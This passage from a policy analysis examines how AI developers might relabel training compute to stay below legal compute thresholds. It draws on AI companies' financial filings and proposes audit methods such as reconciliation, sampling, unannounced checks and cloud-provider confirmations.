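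It is unclear whether an update should raise or lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler noted that better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Cheaper compute brings smaller companies above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. The choice would also affect who has a reason to relabel compute, since the largest developers would have more reason to care about labels if the threshold were closer to the size of their runs.

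### Who checks the figure

In the EU, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, enforces the rules. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require safety measures or a recall, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million. If a developer doesn't notify the Commission that its model has crossed the threshold, the Commission can place the model in the regulated class and fine the developer.

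The guidelines do not require an independent auditor to check the count. Developers must document their assumptions, but if a developer places a model below the threshold, the AI Office would have to ask for the records. It would first need a reason to suspect the model, perhaps unusually good performance for its reported size.

California does not collect compute figures, even from developers above its threshold. A large developer that wrongly treated its model as below 10²⁶ operations could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish the required documents, and only the Attorney General can bring the case. By January 1, 2027, and annually after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. In doing so, it must consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered.

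The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) will require large developers in New York to file a statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, but not compute. The office can require further reporting by rule, so it may be able to add a compute figure without a new law. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

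Employees may be a better source than these filings, as they were at WorldCom and DXC. California's law protects staff who report a violation, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules jobs on the chips and sees how the company labels them might not qualify, though the state's general whistleblower law could still apply. New York's act has no comparable section.

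### Documented cases

Casper and colleagues illustrate narrow accounting with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that trained its V3 model partly on the outputs of a stronger model, R1. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 left out the cost of training R1, which made the project look cheaper than it was. This is not a case of compute relabeling, because the figure was a budget and not a count submitted under a compute law. The final European guidelines would also let a developer leave the training of a teacher model such as R1 out of its count.

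The SEC built its record of misclassified costs over decades, with access to audited accounts and internal emails. Compute regulators have had far less opportunity. The European Commission could not impose fines under the EU rules until August 2026, California does not collect compute figures, and New York's law has not taken effect. Models that were on the European market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. If no regulator has brought a relabeling case by then, that will be weak evidence that developers label their compute correctly.

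## How AI companies book compute in their accounts

California and New York do not collect compute figures, but a developer that wants to sell shares to the public must publish detailed accounts, and compute is one of its largest costs. The fullest public example is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the SEC on October 26, 2026, and amended on November 2 to add third-quarter results. An American company files an S-1 before its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public.

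### What Anthropic filed and what others estimated

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). That spending covers every use of compute, so it is spread over several lines of the income statement. Cost of revenue includes the compute that serves paying customers. Research and development includes the compute for training, research and the use of Claude by Anthropic's own staff. Compute for people who use Claude without paying seems to fall under sales and marketing, which also includes the fees Anthropic pays companies that resell Claude.

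Tom's Hardware took some figures from the filing and estimated others:

| Billion dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 | Filed |
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | 2.33 | 8.95 | Filed |
| Cost of revenue | 1.02 | 2.38 | Filed |
| Free use of Claude | At most 0.12 | At most 0.64 | Estimate |
| Training, research and internal use | At least 1.20 | At least 5.93 | Estimate |

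Cost of revenue may include costs other than compute, so serving paying customers used at most $2.38 billion of compute. Subtracting that amount and an upper limit for free use from the total gives the minimum cost of everything else.

Other filed figures suggest a lower ceiling for free use. Sales, marketing and partnerships cost $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) puts the cost a year earlier at $120 million and attributes $2.7 billion of the increase to fees for resellers and other partners. The fees were therefore at least $2.7 billion, leaving at most about $0.5 billion for advertising, sales staff and free use together. If free use appears only on this line, training, research and internal use took at least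 $6 billion.

None of these figures is for training alone. The research and development expense is larger still, because it also includes researchers' pay. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), a newsletter article on the company's finances, calculated how profit would change if half of that expense were moved elsewhere in the accounts. Its result implies a total research and development expense of about $9.7 billion, of which compute would be a little over three-fifths.

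The filing can also be used to check earlier leaks. OSnews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services* quotes the journalist Ed Zitron, who reported that Anthropic spent $2.66 billion with Amazon's cloud business in the nine months to September 2025, on estimated revenue of $2.55 billion. Filed revenue for that period was $2.545 billion, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investor-research company. Filed compute and infrastructure costs were $4.381 billion, about $1.7 billion more than the leaked Amazon figure, because Anthropic also used other suppliers.

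Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, with $4.1 billion going to research and development and $2.7 billion to inference. The total is compatible with the filed figure for the first nine months. The split is harder to check because it depends on a press report that Anthropic kept 40 percent of its 2025 revenue after serving costs. In the filing, that share was only 12 percent for the first half, though it was rising quickly.

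### Dividing a shared bill

Anthropic needs a rule for dividing the cost of its shared compute between training, research and serving customers. Several rules would be reasonable, and according to Tom's Hardware, the company has not disclosed which one it uses.

Suppose a developer uses 100 chip-hours, 40 to answer customers' questions and 60 for research. It bought 70 of the 100 well in advance for $2 each and the other 30 at short notice for $4 each, so it paid $260 in total.

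| Who pays for the expensive hours | Serving customers | Research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, at the average price of $2.60 | $104 | $156 | $260 |
| Serving, because customer demand made them necessary | $140 | $120 | $260 |
| Research | $80 | $180 | $260 |

The cost of serving customers ranges from $80 to $140 depending on which rule the developer uses, although the invoices and the records of who used the chips stay the same. An auditor could check whether the developer followed its own rule and kept to it from year to year, but would find it harder to show that a different rule was correct.

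Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, but it bought $5 billion of short-term compute when demand exceeded what it could supply, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). The short-term compute cost much more than its long-term contracts. Sacra puts Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure bill for the third quarter at $9.863 billion, so how the company assigned the extra cost could have noticeably changed its reported cost of serving customers.

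This choice affects gross margin, the share of revenue left after cost of revenue, more than any other figure. Anthropic's gross margin rose from 12 percent in the first half of 2025 to 85 percent a year later, while cost of revenue fell from 44 percent of the compute bill to 27 percent. If it had stayed at 44 percent, the 2026 margin would have been about 76 percent. Even if Anthropic had charged all its compute to cost of revenue, the margin would have been 45 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from revenue, which grew 14-fold while the compute bill grew less than fourfold. The change in how the bill was divided explains at most about nine points of the improvement, and there may have been a good reason for it, such as a larger research program.

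### OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai

OpenAI has not published its accounts, but a journalist saw the audited ones. Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, listed the main lines for 2024 and 2025 and reported that the Financial Times had independently verified the documents:

| Billion dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
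| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative expenses | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| **Loss from operations** | **8.78** | **20.92** |

These figures give gross margins of 28 percent in 2024 and 43 percent in 2025. They are better evidence than projections shown to investors because an auditor examined them, but outsiders cannot read the notes that would explain what each line contains.

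The documents also break down OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, its main compute supplier, by accounting line. In 2025 OpenAI recorded $10.59 billion of them as research and development, $6.047 billion as cost of revenue, $527 million as sales and marketing and $42 million as general expenses. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* calculates that Microsoft received about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue. Zitron thinks the $10.59 billion was most likely for training, but research and development could equally include experiments and unreleased models. Some of the payments may not be for compute.

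The two Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 published more detail. Their prospectuses report compute for research separately from compute for inference and from staff costs, and Epoch AI collected the figures:

| Million dollars | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 53 | 27 |
| Research and development compute | 142 | 183 |
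| Inference compute | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 48 | 72 |
| Other | 86 | 48 |
| **Total expenses** | **314** | **312** |

MiniMax spent almost four dollars on research compute for every dollar on inference, and Z.ai spent about twenty. Anthropic's accounts give only upper and lower limits from which to work out a similar ratio, and OpenAI's leaked accounts show only its payments to one supplier. The Hong Kong figures for MiniMax and Z.ai do not break down spending by model, so Denain and Wu had to estimate how much of the research compute went to the final training runs of released models.

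These two prospectuses show that a developer, at least a small one, can publish such a split without much difficulty. Each company decided which jobs were research, so the splits may not be accurate.

### A hypothetical shift in gross margin

Investors watch gross margin closely when they value AI companies, much as analysts watch core earnings. Before the public filing, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's gross margin would become the benchmark for pricing OpenAI's shares. After the filing, the margin appeared in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

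Suppose a company with Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 moved $0.45 billion of compute, about 5 percent of its compute bill, from cost of revenue to research. Nothing in the published figures suggests that Anthropic has done this.

| Billion dollars | As filed | After the hypothetical move |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.29 | 16.29 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.38 | 1.93 |
| **Gross margin** | **85.4%** | **88.1%** |
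| All other operating costs, including research | 14.60 | 15.05 |
| **Loss from operations** | **0.69** | **0.69** |

The margin rises by 2.7 percentage points, while the total compute bill and the operating loss stay the same. This is like moving overheads into a restructuring charge, except that no restructuring has to happen first, because an AI developer has a large research line every quarter. The company could repeat the move every quarter, so the costs would never have to return to cost of revenue, and McVay's test for a fall in the following year would find nothing.

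A reader could also object to the 85.4 percent margin without suspecting any misclassification. Anthropic records model development as research, as software companies normally do. But a software company may sell a program for years after writing it, while models released within the previous six months brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. OnlyCFO therefore asked how much research Anthropic needs just to keep its current revenue. To show how sensitive the margin is, it counted an arbitrary half of research spending as a cost of revenue, which lowered the margin to about 55.5 percent. No accounting standard requires that treatment, but it shows that the line between research and cost of revenue matters far more to an AI developer than a 2.7-point shift would.

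### Profit with and without training

OpenAI and Anthropic have also given investors profit projections both with and without training costs, according to OODA Loop's *An Inside Look at OpenAI and Anthropic’s Finances Ahead of Their IPOs*, a short brief on documents from before their funding rounds earlier in 2026. The difference between the two sets of projections is large. OpenAI expected to spend $121 billion on computing power for AI research in 2028 and to use up $85 billion of cash that year.

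Anthropic's operating loss of $0.69 billion for the first half of 2026 would become a profit of about $5.2 billion without the estimated $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. OpenAI's operating loss for 2025 would fall from $20.9 billion to $10.3 billion without the research payments to Microsoft. These calculations use published figures, and the companies' own calculations may have removed larger or smaller amounts.

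Leaving training costs out of a profit measure resembles leaving out special items, except that training costs recur and have been growing. The best argument for leaving them out is that investors want to know whether a finished model earns more than it costs to run. If it does, a developer could in principle stop training and become profitable.

A developer that stopped training would keep its revenue only as long as customers kept paying for its old models. Anthropic's revenue came mostly from models less than six months old, so a developer that stopped while its competitors continued would probably lose customers quickly. Profit excluding training costs is therefore useful for judging a model already on sale, but a poor guide to what the whole company can earn.

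Because investors see both figures, the practice is closer to Cisco's open exclusion of its inventory write-off than to a hidden shift. The risk of hidden shifting arises once investors watch a figure that excludes training, because every dollar of serving cost that a developer records as training then improves that figure. SafeNet's integration costs grew in the same way after the company had a profit figure that excluded them.

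The rules on non-GAAP figures did not obviously apply to these projections, because both companies were private when they showed them to investors. An S-1 is subject to stricter rules. The adjusted profit in Anthropic's filing includes training costs but, according to Sacra, leaves out share-based pay and certain charitable contributions. In the third quarter of 2026, these exclusions turned an operating loss of $567 million, or minus 3 percent of revenue, into an adjusted operating margin of 15 percent. About $2 billion of the difference was a charge for matching donations. A company that tried to exclude training from a public figure would have to persuade the SEC's staff that training was not a normal, recurring cash expense, which would be difficult for an AI developer.

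The private figures also need care because they only partly match the companies' own accounts. OODA Loop reports that inference costs exceeded half of revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic. That fits OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, where cost of revenue was 57 percent of revenue, but not Anthropic's filing for the first half of 2026, where it was 15 percent. The investor documents were older and Anthropic's margin had changed quickly, which could explain the difference, but the documents may also have counted inference differently, for example by including free use.

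### Opposite reasons to relabel

The wish for a high gross margin and the wish to stay below a compute threshold conflict only for some changes of label:

| Change of label | Effect on gross margin | Effect on the model's training count |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers to research | Rises | None |
| Training to serving customers | Falls | Falls |
| Training to free use | None, if free use is under sales and marketing | Falls |
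| Training to research or evaluation | None | Falls |

A developer that hid training compute among the costs of serving customers would report a lower gross margin, which gives it some reason not to. Investors provide no such check on the last row, because training, research and evaluation all normally belong to research and development, and moving compute between them changes nothing in the accounts. The compute laws also make this relabeling the easiest, because they leave the most room for judgment about research.

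The developer may not have to choose between the two motives, because the compute laws do not appear to require the labels in a compute count to match those in the accounts. A developer could record a batch of experiments as research for both purposes. It could also charge the cost of generating data to research in its accounts and leave that compute out of a model's count because anyone can download the data. Both treatments could be correct, since the accounts record the company's spending and the count measures what went into one model.

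### Why the accounts give no FLOP count

These accounts don't show how many operations went into a model, because they are in dollars and the price of an operation depends on the chip and the contract. Anthropic uses chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and Tom's Hardware found no breakdown of its compute between them. An hour of chip time costs more on a short-term contract than on a long one. Anthropic will lease some of its chips from Broadcom, a chip company, for about $161.2 billion in rent, excluding interest. If these count as finance leases under American accounting rules, Anthropic will report the interest below operating profit. A developer that rented identical chips from a cloud company would report the whole cost as an operating expense.

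Compute spending also tracks the compute a company has available more closely than the compute it uses. Anthropic says it recognizes the expense "as compute becomes available to us", so an idle chip on a long contract costs as much as a busy one.

The dollar figures give only a rough idea of how much compute went into training. On Denain and Wu's assumptions about chip speed, utilization and rent, the $5.93 billion that Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use would buy between 1.1 × 10²⁷ and 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, though Anthropic's actual chips and prices may not fit those assumptions. Final training runs took between about 10 and 23 percent of research compute at the three companies that Denain and Wu examined. If the same were true of Anthropic, its final runs would have used between 10²⁶ and 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in total, an elevenfold range.

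That total would still cover several models. Anthropic's current range includes Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1, but separate products don't always come from separate training runs. Sacra notes that Mythos 5.1 uses the same underlying model as Fable 5.1. At the low end, a single model could account for all 10²⁶ FLOP and be right at the American threshold, or several could share it and all fall below. Accounts also divide costs by year, so if a developer generated data in December and trained on it in March, the costs would fall in two different years, even though all the compute would count toward one model.

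The sums that matter for a threshold are small compared with those that matter to investors. On the same assumptions, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost at most $56 million, or about 0.6 percent of Anthropic's compute bill for six months. Moving that entire expense from research to cost of revenue would lower the gross margin by about a third of a percentage point.

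## Which procedures and rules would work for compute

An auditor cannot work out from dollar figures like Anthropic's how many operations went into one model, so a compute audit would need its own ledger. Here is one for another invented developer, this time near the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. All of model D's training took place in this year. The chip-hours are based on an assumed top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, of which each chip achieves 30 percent.

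| Heading | 10²⁶ FLOP | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| **Training of model D** | **0.9** | **83** |
| Research | 1.6 | 148 |
| Evaluation | 0.3 | 28 |
| Inference | 2.0 | 185 |
| Unexplained | 0.2 | 19 |
| **Total** | **5.0** | **463** |

Model D is 0.1 below the threshold. If the compute recorded under the other headings includes slightly more than 0.1 that really went into training Model D, the laws of California and New York would apply. The 0.1 gap is 2 percent of the year's total and 6.25 percent of research compute. An auditor who accepted any error below 5 percent of the total would therefore accept this one, even though it determines whether those laws apply.

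The permitted error must therefore depend on how close the model is to the threshold, just as SAB 99 tells auditors to ask whether a small error hid a missed forecast. An error of 0.1 would not matter if model D had used 0.5. At 0.9, Europe's 30 percent margin for estimates would be far too wide, because the true figure could be as high as 1.17.

### Reconciling every heading to one total

Regulation G's reconciliations reduced the open exclusion of recurring costs, but companies seem to have moved some of those costs into special items instead.

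*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the equivalent for compute. An outsider verifies how much compute a developer used, then checks that declared uses account for nearly all of it, and ideally all. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) applies the idea to thresholds. A developer could account for every workload, up to the full capacity of its data centers, to show that it had not trained a model above a limit.

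Accounting checks are harder to apply to FLOP because nobody keeps a double-entry record of them. When a company pays a bill, its books show both the expense and the fall in its bank balance, and the supplier has a record too, whereas operations produce no such records. Chip-hours are much easier to check, because suppliers bill for them and a chip cannot be in two places at once. About 53,000 chips running all year would supply the 463 million chip-hours in the ledger, and an auditor could check that chip count against purchase records, leases and cloud invoices.

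The reconciliation should be in chip-hours, with the conversion into FLOP as a separate step, because a small error in the conversion would be enough to hide the mislabeled compute. If the auditor assumed that the chips achieved 31 percent of their top speed instead of 30, the total would rise by about 0.17 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than model D's distance from the threshold.

The rule must also specify which operations count. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the developer had calculated model D's 0.9 from the model's design, and its chips had repeated calculations in the same proportion, they would have performed 1.35. Casper and colleagues want to count every operation the hardware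 performs, including theoretically unnecessary ones. They warn that excluding repeated calculations and discarded branches would let developers omit much of their work.

The unexplained 0.2 in the ledger is twice model D's distance from the threshold, so the reconciliation cannot show that the model is below it. A regulator could count unexplained compute toward the model nearest the threshold until the developer explains it, which would put model D at 1.1. This rule would be strict, since jobs crash and logs go missing in any large data center. But the developer would only need to explain a little over half of the 0.2 to bring the model back below the threshold. IAS 38 has a similar default for projects where a company cannot separate research from development.

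Even a complete reconciliation would not detect compute recorded under the wrong heading. If the developer records 0.11 of model D's training as research, the total is still 5.0 and the unexplained amount is still 0.2. The experience with special items suggests that developers would have more incentive to record other compute as research once a regulator started asking about the unexplained amount.

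### Definitions and defaults

In company accounts, written definitions seem to have helped honest staff and investigators more than they deterred misclassification. For compute, the choice of definition can also decide whether a law applies. Suppose model D's developer has classified two jobs as research. One used 0.05 to generate private practice problems, which later went into model D's training data. The other was an early run that used 0.08 before the developer stopped it, and the developer later continued model D's training from its saved copy. Under the European method both jobs count, and model D has used 1.03. Under the American laws, the developer could argue that generating practice problems was not part of the "original training run". Of the two jobs, it would then count only the early run, for a total of 0.98.

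Nobody in this example has falsified a record. A list of examples attached to the American definition would settle the dispute, preferably before the developer started the jobs. A regulator could add to the list by publishing dated answers, as the SEC's staff do on non-GAAP figures.

Some jobs serve several purposes. In one run, engineers might compare two training methods, keep the better copy as the starting point for model D, and use what they learned on model E. As with shared synthetic data, a compute rule can count the whole run toward every model that starts from its values or trains on its data, while the ledger includes it only once in the yearly total. The run would then count toward model D but not model E, which uses only what the engineers learned. Each job would need one heading and a separate list of the models that use its values or data.

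Because purpose is hard to audit, a rule should ask where the output of a job went, and treat stated intentions as secondary.

### The same label for the same work

A compute version of Cost Accounting Standard 402, the consistency rule for defense contractors, would require a developer to keep the same label for the same type of workload. If the developer changed a label, it would have to restate the compute figures for earlier models, as the SEC's staff may ask companies to do with non-GAAP figures, and report the current model's compute under both the old and new labels.

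Suppose that the developer counted the generation of training data as training last year, and moved it to research this year:

| Training compute, 10²⁶ FLOP | Last year's model | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Data generation counted as training | 0.85 | 1.02 |
| Data generation counted as research | 0.78 | 0.90 |

Without restatement, a regulator would see 0.85 followed by 0.90, which looks like ordinary growth. The full table shows that relabeling took model D below the threshold. Because a model's count is cumulative, the restatement would have to go back to the first job that contributed to the model, even if that job ran several years earlier.

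Requiring consistent labels is a weaker safeguard in AI than in defense contracting, because AI developers regularly invent new kinds of work and could label each one freely the first time. Before the first large job of a new kind, the regulator could at least require the developer to describe in writing how it will label the compute, as large defense contractors describe their accounting practices in advance.

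### Tracing a sample of jobs to their records

Cynthia Cooper found WorldCom's misplaced line costs by examining the asset accounts where they had been recorded. A compute auditor would likewise start with jobs labeled research and trace them back to their source records. The auditor could not check them all, because a large developer's job log would probably be much longer than the spreadsheet that overwhelmed the controller's staff at DXC.

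Financial auditors often deal with long ledgers by sampling in proportion to money, so that a $1 million invoice is a thousand times as likely to come up as a $1,000 one. The compute auditor can list the research jobs one after another, with a running total that ends at 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. She picks a random number between zero and that total and examines the job in which it falls. Each pick is a draw. If a share *p* of research compute is mislabeled, each draw misses it with a probability of 1 − *p*, so after *n* draws:

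chance of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 6.25 percent, 47 draws give a 95 percent chance of at least one hit. Sampling by job instead of by compute would be far less efficient. If all the mislabeled compute were in five large jobs out of 10,000 research jobs, an auditor who picked jobs regardless of size would have to examine about 4,500 for the same chance.

The number of draws depends on how close the model is to the threshold:

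| Model D's declared training, 10²⁶ FLOP | Distance to the threshold | Share of research that would have to be mislabeled | Draws for a 95 percent chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 31.25% | 8 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 12.5% | 23 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 6.25% | 47 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.25% | 239 |

These figures hold only if the auditor recognizes every mislabeled job she draws. If she recognizes only half of them, she needs 95 draws instead of 47, and if she recognizes one in five, she needs 239. She would also want to sample jobs outside research, because the missing 0.1 could be under evaluation or inference. Sampling all three headings together takes 116 draws.

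One mislabeled job in 47 draws suggests that about 2 percent of research compute is mislabeled, which would put model D below the threshold, at 0.93. But the true share could plausibly be as high as 9.7 percent, which would put it above the threshold, at about 1.06. The auditor would have to draw more jobs, or examine all the largest ones, before concluding whether model D crossed the threshold.

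The scheduling log shows who started each job, when, and on which chips. The code and settings show what the job did. The best evidence is what happened to the output, because an auditor can check whether model D's training began from values the job saved or used data it generated. That record could expose a false explanation, as the landlord's notice did at DXC.

Two recent methods could make such records harder to falsify. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system in which a developer stores hashes, short codes that would no longer match the records of a training run if anyone altered them. A checker then chooses part of the run, and protected hardware repeats that part and compares the results. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) certify a run using quick fingerprints of the model's behavior and occasional replays. Their method can also show whether a run used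 particular data, so an auditor could test a claim that a research job's output was not used to train model D.

Liu and Sharma tested their method on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, far smaller than any model trained with close to 10²⁶ FLOP. Both methods start from a run that the developer has recorded, so they could not reveal a job missing from the ledger. Only the reconciliation would catch that. The methods also do not settle the legal question of what counts as training.

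### Unannounced checks

The compute equivalent of a defense auditor's floor check would be to save the list of running jobs at a random moment, pick chips from it at random, and ask the people who started the jobs on those chips to explain them. If 2 percent of the year's compute is mislabeled, each pick has a 2 percent chance of landing on it, and 149 picks spread over the year give a 95 percent chance of landing on it at least once.

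Saving the list may be more useful than the interviews. Early in the year, the developer doesn't yet know how close model D will come to the threshold, so it has less reason to choose labels with the total in mind. The auditor can compare the saved labels with the ledger at the end of the year, and the developer would need to explain any job that had moved from training to research.

In a compute audit, physical inspections would help confirm the total number of chip-hours but would not show whether those hours were reported under the right headings. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes scheduled or unannounced inspections in which officials check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips. It rates on-site inspections as highly effective for confirming where chips are, though costly. Inspectors also have to test that the equipment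 works. In a 2026 American indictment, prosecutors alleged that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro had staged an inspection with non-working replica servers.

Sensors could help check the headings under which compute is reported, without access to a developer's code. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A statistical model, fitted only to the declared work of inference and idling, flagged anything that looked different, including at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. Running continuously, it caught all 188 test episodes of training mixed into inference, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

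The test used one chip running a small model and did not include an operator who adapted to the detector. The method also depends on a clean recording of the declared work. Kimpson found that a recording contaminated with training could leave the monitor unable to detect training, without setting off any alarm. Feeding the monitor known training from time to time exposed some of these failures but not all.

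The more serious limit for model D is that the sensor only separates training from inference. Most research on models is also training, so the sensor can't distinguish an experiment from a final run, which involves the same kinds of calculation. It could help confirm the 2.0 under inference, and perhaps some of the 0.3 under evaluation, but not the 1.6 under research.

### Signatures and protected staff

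The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made executives certify their companies' accounts, but nobody has measured the effect of certification separately from the rest of the act. The main argument for certification is that it identifies a responsible person. In the SafeNet and ADM cases, regulators could penalize individual executives as well as the company.

A certificate for compute would need to be specific. The certifying officer could confirm that the ledger includes every chip-hour, that staff chose each label under the written definitions when the job started, and that the list of later changes is complete. This officer should control how the developer assigns its chips. If anyone who certifies part of the ledger adds a note about missing documents, as DXC's assistant controller did, the rule could require that note to go to the regulator with the compute count.

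The penalties in current law vary widely in strength. On Denain and Wu's assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs between $120 million and $560 million. The maximum penalty for one violation in California or New York is less than 3 percent of that. The European maximum rises with worldwide revenue, so it is a serious threat to a large developer. A ban from serving as a company officer, like the one Kenneth Mueller accepted in the SafeNet settlement, might worry an individual more than a fine that the company could pay.

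As at WorldCom and DXC, employees may be the first to notice a wrong label, especially those who schedule jobs, generate training data or keep the usage records. Neither American AI law clearly protects them. A better rule would protect anyone who works with compute records and let them bypass their managers and go to the regulator, as Cooper went to WorldCom's audit committee.

One engineer sees only some of the jobs, and may not know that model D is close to a threshold or that the developer left a particular run out of its count. The staff who label a model's jobs would therefore need to see its running total of compute. The risk is that a manager could use the same total to work out how much compute to relabel to stay under the threshold.

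### Two reports with opposite rewards

Investors like to see a low cost of serving customers, but a compute law gives a developer reason to report little training. A regulator could use this conflict by requiring developers to reconcile their compute ledgers with their financial accounts.

Suppose the developer moves 0.11 of model D's training to inference in its compute report. At the ledger's rate, that is about 10.2 million chip-hours, or about $20 million at $2 an hour. If the accounts still record that as research and development, they conflict with the compute report. If the developer changes the accounts to match, its cost of revenue rises and its gross margin falls.

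| Mislabeling in the compute report | Correct line in the accounts | Do the reports disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Training recorded as serving customers | Research and development | Yes |
| Training recorded as free use | Research and development | Yes |
| Training recorded as research | Research and development | No |
| Training recorded as evaluation | Research and development | No |

The comparison would also work in the other direction. If a company recorded part of the cost of serving customers as research to improve its margin, the compute ledger would show more inference than the serving costs in its accounts would cover.

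It has to use chip-hours, however, because ordinary variation in chip prices between contracts could easily hide the $20 million in dollar figures. Serving customers costs $370 million in this example, so the $20 million is a difference of about 5.5 percent.

The check covers the 2.0 under inference but misses the 1.9 under research and evaluation, the last two rows of the table, because the accounts combine those two categories with training.

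If a developer capitalized the cost of its models, accounting rules and the compute law could give it opposite incentives for labeling compute within research and development. Under IAS 38, a developer that wanted a higher profit this year would prefer to record compute as the development of model D, because it could spread the cost over later years. The compute law would reward it for calling the same compute research. But a developer that earns most of its revenue from recent models, as Anthropic does, would gain little by spreading the cost over several years.

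Auditors can also use costs to fill gaps in the compute record. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer that buys queries or other outside services may not know how much compute they took, but the invoice has a clear price an auditor can check. If model D's developer bought training data generated by another company's model, the purchase would appear in the accounts even if the compute ledger had no entry for it.

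### What cloud providers could confirm

A financial auditor asks a company's bank to confirm its balance. Cloud companies could do something similar for compute, at least where a developer rents its chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* examined what they already record and what they could work out from it:

| Question | Could a cloud provider answer it? |
|---|---|
| How many chips did the developer rent, and for how long? | Yes, from its billing records |
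| How much compute could any single run have used? | Yes, as an upper limit |
| Was a very large job training or inference? | Probably |
| Did a job belong to model D or to general research? | Not without the developer's code and data |

The billing records are the strongest evidence, since customers would find them very difficult or impossible to alter. They also make it simple to exempt smaller developers. If a developer's total compute use over the relevant period is below 10²⁶ FLOP, none of its models can have crossed the threshold, and nobody needs to examine its labels. The invented developer used 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, so this upper limit on any one model's compute can't show whether model D crossed the threshold.

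Providers can also use technical data, such as how hard the chips work and how they communicate, to classify a job. One study cited in *Governing Through the Cloud* distinguished ten AI model designs with 95 percent accuracy. But researchers had mostly run the test workloads themselves, under more uniform conditions than a commercial data center would have. An error rate of 5 percent could also be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

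Customer bills are a further outside record of inference. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), all four AI vendors it examined count the tokens in each request and bill customers for them. Suppose the invented developer's models perform 10¹² operations per token. Its 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP of inference would then correspond to 200 trillion tokens, and bills for only 190 trillion would leave 0.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP unexplained. Customers have their own copies of the bills, which the developer cannot change. The estimate is rough, because operations per token differ between models and the developer's free users and own staff receive no bill. It could still limit how much compute the developer can plausibly claim to have spent on paying customers.

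A regulator would need to add up confirmations from several providers, because no single provider sees all of a developer's compute. Tom's Hardware lists Anthropic's compute deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda, as well as the chips it leases from Broadcom. For export controls, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers report each large customer's compute twice a year, after checking the sum of its jobs against the chip-hours they billed. Providers would also share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Avellar and Grunewald class these audits as novel and expect them to be only moderately effective, because a sophisticated customer could still get around them.

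The providers also have conflicts of interest. *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, and that they and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. A provider that invests in a developer might be reluctant to report a problem, and a developer might not want a competitor to study its jobs. Both concerns are much smaller for billing totals than for judgments about what a job was for, so a regulator should rely on providers mainly for the totals.

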